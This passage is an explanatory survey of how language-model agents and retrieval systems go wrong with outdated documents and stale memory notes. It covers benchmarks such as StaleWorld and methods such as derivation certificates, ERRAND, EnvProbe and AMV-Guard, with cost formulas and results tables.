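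Part of the loss may come from the test's rules, because in the procedure Qian and colleagues describe, a simulated action uses up one of the agent's limited steps, just as a real one does. Agents that called the simulator more often succeeded less often, but harder tasks probably prompted more calls. The models had not been trained in when to consult a simulator, and newer models may do better.

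### When memory was right

Models can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a correct answer because of a bad document. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform rules, such as the withdrawal of routine beta-blockers after some heart attacks. They took the questions each model had answered correctly from memory and showed it a document with the old recommendation. Without any instruction to trust the document, a small Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct medical answers and a small Qwen model abandoned 37%. When told to follow the document, they abandoned 66% and 75%. Larger models were not generally safer. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers after seeing a single outdated document.

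The same models followed up-to-date documents 97% to 100% of the time, which is why retrieval usually helps. Whether it helps in a given case depends on the quality of the memory and the documents. Suppose a model follows current documents 97% of the time, loses 37% of its correct answers when given outdated documents, and never corrects a wrong answer by using an outdated document. If its memory is right on 90% of questions, retrieval raises accuracy only when more than about 83% of the documents are current. If its memory is right on only 23%, as Luna's was for facts that had changed, the threshold falls to about 10%.

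Documents can also mislead without being out of date. Hu and colleagues took questions that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed and reran them, first with only the documents needed for the answer and then with the other search results added. In the most common type of failure, the model answered correctly from the needed documents alone but wrongly when the others were included. Choosing the newest page does not solve this problem. A 2026 page may correctly name the artist with the most Album of the Year awards, but it gives the wrong answer to a question about who has won the most if sound engineers count too. In two earlier benchmarks, nearly all the misleading documents were older than the right one, so a model could do well by picking the latest.

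Language models have difficulty using dates even when the dates are accurate. Ahmed and colleagues showed four models the same old document with two different dates for "today", one before the recommendation lapsed and one after, and the answers changed only modestly. When the prompt also stated when the recommendation had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. Most web pages carry no expiry date, because their writers could not know when the advice would change. Ranking newer documents higher reduced the share of overturned answers by 5 to 10 percentage points when the dates were correct, but incorrect dates could put the outdated document first.

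## Outdated notes in the memory of language-model agents

A language model's weights change only when its developers train it again, but an agent built on the model can write notes at any time and read them in later tasks. For example, the first time a user asks an assistant to repay a friend, the assistant may have to search the contacts, match a phone number to a payment account and learn how the payment app works. If it writes down the result, it can skip these steps next time. Gu (2026), in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, compares three agent programs that keep such memory between sessions. Claude Code saves text notes automatically, OpenClaw searches its earlier conversations, and CheetahClaws records how confident and how recent each note is. Gu lists drift among the typical failures of agent memory.

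### How a true note becomes a confident error

*When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to a friend and provides the friend's phone number. The agent finds the number in the contacts, looks up the payment account linked to it, pays, and stores the account in a note. Some days later the contacts change, and the number now leads to a different account. When the user asks again, the agent finds its note, skips the lookup and pays the wrong person.

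Most agents search their notes for text that resembles the current request. When the contacts change, the note and the request stay the same, so the note matches as well as it did when it was true. Like the map that marks a gate "open", the note also includes no indication that it could be wrong.

Four other benchmarks from 2026 test how agents handle outdated memory. According to Ren and Zhang's summary, StaleBench shows that this kind of search can rank an outdated fact above the current one, and WK-Drift shows that outdated instructions can make an agent perform worse than it would with no memory. Supersede tests whether agents update facts about their users. STALE tests whether models detect when a conversation implies that an earlier fact no longer holds, and the best model was right 55.2% of the time, according to *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*. In all four benchmarks, the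 agent receives a new statement or some notice of the change, which it usually doesn't when a database changes between sessions.

### Twin worlds, one of which changes

StaleWorld, a benchmark that Ren and Zhang published in November 2026, tests agents on this silent kind of change. It has 787 tasks in simulated apps for payments, messages, contacts, music and notes. An agent attempts each task six times, keeping its memory from one attempt to the next, and does this in two copies of the same world. One copy stays the same, while in the other an edit to the database after the third attempt changes the right answer or the right target of an action.

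The unchanged copy is needed because success rates also move for other reasons. Agents with memory improve with practice, for example, which would hide some of the damage. Ren and Zhang therefore use a measure called difference-in-differences:

effect = (after − before, in the changed world) − (after − before, in the unchanged world)

With ordinary retrieval memory, which adds the best-matching notes to the prompt, success in the changed world fell from 78.4% on the first three attempts to 18.4% on the last three. In the unchanged world, it rose from 78.6% to 83.4%. The effect is the difference between these two changes, (18.4 − 78.4) − (83.4 − 78.6) = −64.8 percentage points, compared with −2.8 points without memory.

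| Last three attempts | Success, unchanged world | Success, changed world | Cost per success, changed world | Actions on a wrong target, changed world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 72.4% | 68.9% | 219 | 1 |
| Retrieval memory | 83.4% | 18.4% | 379 | 143 |
| Notes with checkable premises | 80.7% | 70.6% | 163 | 1 |

The success rates and costs cover 700 of the tasks. Each call to an app costs one unit, each call to the language model costs five, and every 1,000 tokens cost one. The last column covers 849 attempts at tasks that consist of actions, such as sending a payment.

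When the agent with retrieval memory had solved a question before the change, it gave the outdated answer in all 1,260 attempts afterwards. In 17% of attempts at action tasks, it paid, messaged or changed the wrong target. Yet it completed more of these tasks than the agent without memory (43.3% against 37.1%), because its notes still helped with the steps that had not changed. The memory would therefore have looked like an improvement to anyone who counted only completed tasks.

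Better search does not help. In another test, 56 tasks shared one memory and the user reworded every request. The search found the right note about 96% of the time, but the success rate fell from 91.7% in the unchanged world to 25.6% in the changed one.

These figures describe an extreme case, because every edit changes the very fact a note depends on. If only a fraction x of the facts had changed, the success rates would, by simple proportion, be 83.4 − 65.0x with retrieval memory, 72.4 − 3.5x without memory and 80.7 − 10.1x with checkable premises. Retrieval memory would then beat no memory if fewer than 18% of the facts had changed, and it would beat checkable premises if fewer than 5% had. But this calculation counts a payment to a stranger as no worse than an unfinished task.

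### Notes that store their premises

Ren and Zhang propose storing each conclusion with the facts it rests on and a read-only query for each fact. They call the facts and queries a derivation certificate. For the payment, the certificate contains the phone number, the contact it belongs to and that contact's account. Before the agent reuses the note, a program runs the queries and compares the results with the stored values. The agent uses the note if they all match and otherwise solves the task from scratch. The queries never involve the language model, and in one set of tests they averaged six or seven app calls per attempt.

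On the first attempt after the change, the program rejected all 537 outdated notes. It also accepted no outdated notes in 4,615 later and parallel reuses. When edits changed only unrelated records, it rejected none of the 3,271 valid notes. The agent's success rate still fell by 10 points compared with the unchanged world, mostly because the agent had to solve the task again after a note was rejected and often ran out of its 15 model calls.

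The perfect scores partly reflect the design of the test. Ren and Zhang wrote the checks by hand for each kind of task, and before the experiment they confirmed that every check rejected the outdated target in the changed world. The results therefore show that such checks work when someone foresaw the change.

For 87 other tasks, the language model had to write its own checks, and it produced usable ones for 54. After the change, the agent succeeded 55.9% of the time, compared with 36.8% with retrieval memory and 55.2% with no memory. Its notes thus no longer did harm, but their main benefit was a lower cost per success (255 units, against 332 without memory). The model's checks also accepted 3 of 37 outdated notes, because each of the three left out a premise that had changed.

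### Trust, verify or solve again

An agent that finds a relevant note can trust it, verify it or ignore it and solve the task again. Let p be the probability that the note is outdated and L the loss from acting on an outdated note. If reusing a valid note takes almost no effort and a fresh solution is always right, the expected costs are

trust: pL

verify: C_check + p × C_solve

solve again: C_solve

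Verifying is therefore better than solving again if C_check is below (1 − p) × C_solve, which is the condition Ren and Zhang give. It is better than trusting if C_check is below p × (L − C_solve). The table sets C_check to 7 units and C_solve to 100, roughly as in StaleWorld, and sets the loss L to 500.

| Chance that the note is outdated | Trust | Verify | Solve again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 8 | 100 |
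| 10% | 50 | 17 | 100 |
| 50% | 250 | 57 | 100 |
| 95% | 475 | 102 | 100 |

Verifying costs least when the chance that the note is outdated is between about 2% and 93%. If the loss from an error were 5,000, verifying would be worthwhile once that chance reached 0.14%. If the loss were only 50, the agent should always trust the note, because solving the task again would cost more than the error.

A check stops being useful when it takes as much work as the task. In a simulation with artificial data, Ren and Zhang found that checking a fact about a single item took about half as much effort as solving the task again, but checking a total that depended on many items took as much effort as recalculating it.

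A simpler policy is to discard notes at a fixed age. Ren and Zhang compared this with live checks over ten attempts at each of 49 tasks, with relevant and irrelevant changes at irregular times:

| Policy | Success after relevant changes | Model calls per attempt after irrelevant changes | Cost per success, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every note | 12.0% | 2.97 | 88 |
| Discard after 2 attempts | 69.6% | 7.05 | 113 |
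| Discard after 3 attempts | 70.1% | 5.57 | 99 |
| Discard after 4 attempts | 65.8% | 4.87 | 91 |
| Discard after a failure | 70.1% | 2.98 | 76 |
| Check premises before use | 89.1% | 0.94 | 59 |

Short lifetimes cause the agent to discard many notes that are still right, while long ones leave more outdated notes in use. An agent can discard a note after a failure only if it learns of the failure, and a person who has paid a stranger may not discover the mistake for weeks. Besides its checks, the last policy can repeat a stored series of actions without calling the model, and after a failed check it identifies the changed facts for the model. These two advantages probably account for some of its lead.

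### When checks compete with the work

A StaleWorld check takes only a few database queries. Wu and colleagues built their system, ERRAND, around their formula for the value of a check. It is for agents whose checks use up actions they need for their work.

Researchers gave Qwen3-8B, a small language model, 26 notes about a simulated world of sites, paths and goods, and had it carry out orders there for 2,000 steps. The model's weights did not change during the test. Every note was true at the start, but the facts then changed, and changed back, at random. Among the facts that changed most often, each matched its note for 167 steps on average and then differed for 50. An agent that never made special checks succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that relied on a note when the note was true and 6.3% when it was false.

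Each check takes one action plus the travel to the site, and in the main test the agent could use at most 12 actions in 100 for checks. ERRAND first uses what the agent observes during its ordinary work to confirm or correct notes about the places it passes, so notes about busy routes mostly stay current without special trips. For other notes, ERRAND multiplies the value of a check by how often the agent uses the note and how long the answer should stay useful, then divides by the number of actions needed. It makes the check only if the result exceeds a threshold, which rises when the action budget runs short.

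| Policy | Success on all steps where a check could matter | Share of steps spent on checks |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 51.1% | 0% |
| Random checks | 60.8% | 10.6% |
| Checks at fixed intervals | 61.4% | 10.8% |
| Eager checks | 61.9% | 12.1% |
| ERRAND | 71.9% | 10.9% |
| Eager checks, no limit | 67.4% | 70.7% |
| ERRAND, no limit | 71.4% | 11.0% |

The eager policy, which checks the most doubtful note whenever the budget allows, did hardly better than random checks. Most of ERRAND's advantage therefore comes from choosing which notes to check rather than from checking more.

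Without a limit, ERRAND used 11.0% of steps, while the eager policy used 70.7% and still had a lower success rate. The eager policy's notes were no worse. On steps where the agent used a note, it succeeded 59.9% of the time under the eager policy and 58.6% under ERRAND, a difference within the variation between runs. The eager policy probably had a lower success rate overall because it left so little time for the orders.

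One pair of runs shows how evidence gained without a separate check can help an agent. The type of fuse that a customer required changed at step 641. The eager agent had last checked it at step 503, and at step 720 it delivered the old type, which the customer rejected. The ERRAND agent happened to learn the new type at step 690 while checking something else at the same place, and its delivery succeeded.

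Wu and colleagues also tested an agent that always identified outdated notes correctly and hid them from the model. It succeeded on 53.8% of steps, barely more than with no checks, because hiding an outdated note did not supply the current information.

ERRAND's success depends on estimating doubt well. When Wu and colleagues made it give confirmations and contradictions the same weight, its success rate fell by 13 points. They also varied the rate of change tenfold in a second simulated world. As facts changed faster, the success rate of an agent that checked at intervals based on published typical lifetimes of facts fell from 68.3% to 46.7%. ERRAND's stayed between 66.5% and 69.7%, at most 2.9 points behind a version given the true rate. But the facts in these worlds flip at random between two values, which matches the assumption in the formulas. Real facts may change in batches, as when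 a company reorganises, or take values nobody has recorded before.

The size of the model matters too. With a model half as large, ERRAND's lead over eager checks shrank from 10.0 points to 2.1.

### Notes that contradict what the agent sees

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, removed the cost of looking altogether. Their agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid of ice with holes in it. At every step it sees the whole current grid, and its memory holds one note per square, written before some of the squares changed. In the main test about 14% of these notes were wrong. The table gives the share of 250 attempts per condition in which the agent fell into a hole:

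| | No notes | Outdated notes included | Notes after a check by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 31.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |

When GPT-4o fell into a hole, it did so after 8.5 steps on average, while its successful crossings took 14.5. This suggests that it followed its notes straight into holes that were visible on the grid in its prompt. The agents in simulated homes that overlooked a knife on the table made a similar mistake.

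The current grid contained all the useful information in the notes, so the notes could add little and could do a lot of harm. This explains why hiding outdated notes worked here but helped so little in Wu and colleagues' world, where the agent could not see the facts that had replaced them. It also makes the test a poor guide to the value of memory in general.

The small effect on Qwen suggests that some newer models handle visible contradictions well. StaleWorld is harder in this respect because the agent sees nothing that contradicts the note until it checks. None of the experiments in this section used the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show how often those models would check without being told to.

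GPT-4o did not succeed significantly more often with perfect labels for the outdated notes than with its own check. It still walked into some holes after the misleading notes were gone. A current image is also not useful if the model cannot read it. When Sun and Zhang showed the grid as an image, GLM marked 5.0% of the correct "safe" notes as outdated, and only 4.5% of the "safe" notes for squares that had become holes. It was in effect ignoring the image, although it had detected outdated notes well when the grid came as text.

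### Which belief to check first

In *Ask the World Before Acting*, Song and Cai (2026) developed EnvProbe, which also has to limit its checks. The agent keeps a table of beliefs about tools, objects or routes. Before each action, EnvProbe adds up four scores for every belief: its importance to the task, how closely the next action depends on it, the time since the last check and the model's own uncertainty. If the highest total passes a threshold, the agent looks up that belief's true value, which takes one step.

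Song and Cai mainly measure the share of the agent's beliefs that are right at the end. With GPT-4o mini, EnvProbe scored 43.1% on tasks that required a chain of tools, compared with 31.3% for checks at regular intervals. On spatial tasks, the scores were 34.1% and 30.3%. But the paper also reports that an agent that never checked scored 38.7% on spatial tasks, higher than EnvProbe. The numbers may come from different sets of runs, since another method is listed at 35.2% in one comparison and 30.3% in the next. The evidence that EnvProbe helps is therefore much stronger for the tool tasks.

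On those tasks, Song and Cai also removed one score at a time. Final accuracy fell by 15.9 points without importance, by 12.1 without the link to the next action, and by only 2.6 without the time since the last check. Wu and colleagues found something similar: ranking notes by age alone lowered ERRAND's success rate from 71.3% to 64.7%.

Removing the model's uncertainty raised the accuracy of EnvProbe's beliefs from 43.1% to 48.8% but cut the share of completed tasks from 20.5% to 8.2%, partly because every check uses a step that the task needed. This resembles the result for the world models whose better predictions led to worse plans.

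### Why the cost of a wrong action should decide

A note's age affects how likely it is to be outdated, but not how much harm a mistake would do. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* extends its example of a routine shipment and a valuable one to a choice between acting, checking and declining to act.

Suppose the stored address is wrong with probability 0.1. A check costs 1 and gives the right result nine times in ten, and declining to ship loses 10. If a shipment to a wrong address loses θ, the expected losses are

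ship without checking: 0.1θ

check, and ship only if the check confirms the address: 1 + 0.18 × 10 + 0.01θ

decline: 10

The check contradicts the address 18% of the time and confirms a wrong address 1% of the time. The agent should therefore ship without checking if θ is below about 31, check if θ is between 31 and 720, and decline without checking if θ is higher, because the item is then too valuable to ship on the basis of a check with a 10% error rate. With a perfect check, the agent should check whenever θ is above 20, however valuable the item.

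The AMV-Guard system lists the premises of each action, estimates the chance that each is wrong and chooses which to check based on the value of checking them. In one test, the researchers kept the memory fixed and varied only the loss from a mistake. AMV-Guard made checks in 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. It let through no harmful actions in the high-loss cases, whereas a version that ignored the size of the loss let them through in 64.2% of those cases.

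The researchers then compared it with other policies, including an adapted version of EnvProbe, in two simulated environments:

| | Harmful actions, ToolSandbox | Tasks completed, ToolSandbox | Harmful actions, AppWorld | Tasks completed, AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 66.7% | 68.2% | 18.9% | 35.5% |
| Check everything | 23.7% | 74.6% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| EnvProbe, adapted | 49.0% | 74.5% | 17.4% | 23.0% |
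| AMV-Guard | 0% | 73.9% | 7.9% | 28.0% |

EnvProbe does badly on harm here, but its designers built it to correct beliefs and gave it no way to decline an action. AMV-Guard had a 0% harm rate in ToolSandbox, but it allowed an action in only 44% of cases, compared with 87% for EnvProbe. The 0% also excludes harm from mistakes in planning or in understanding the user. With those included, 7.0% of cases ended in harm.

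In AppWorld, AMV-Guard more than halved the harmful actions but completed fewer tasks than an agent that never checked. In StaleWorld, which uses the same simulated apps, checking raised success after a change compared with both retrieval memory and no memory. The tests differ in several ways. Half of the AppWorld cases had no outdated notes, and in those cases checks could hinder the agent but not help it. AMV-Guard also ran in a simplified form in AppWorld, with one combined check per action. It can refuse to act, whereas Ren and Zhang's agent solves the task again.

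The value of L or θ must be estimated or chosen. In ToolSandbox, the researchers estimated most of the losses from training cases in which the simulator reported the damage. Outside a simulator, someone has to decide how much worse a misdirected payment is than a delayed one. A wrong value shifts the point at which the agent stops checking, and the agent could not detect the mistake from its memory.

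### Premises that no cheap check covers

A check detects only changes in the premises it reads. To verify which song a user has played most, StaleWorld's short check reads the list of songs and the play counts of the previous top three. If a song from further down overtakes all three, the values it reads can stay the same. Ren and Zhang made 18 such changes, and the short check missed every one. A check that read all the play counts caught all 18 but needed 27.6 app calls on average instead of 8.8. This still took much less work than solving the task again.

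When an action is unfamiliar, a language model has to work out which premises it depends on. With new tools, new data formats and informal wording, AMV-Guard's method found 92% to 96% of the critical premises, and the system let through harmful actions in 8% to 15% of cases. The system can't check a premise it has failed to list, however many checks it is allowed to run.

Some premises can't be checked, so the agent has to act or decline based on its estimate. In the shipping example, it should ship if a wrong address would lose less than 100, and otherwise ask for help or leave the item where it is.

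Other people can also change a record between the check and the action, which StaleWorld does not simulate. The record that the agent checks its note against can also be out of date. If the friend has closed the payment account but nobody has updated the contacts, every stored premise still matches and the agent sends the money to the old account. This cannot happen in StaleWorld, because it simulates nothing outside the apps' databases.
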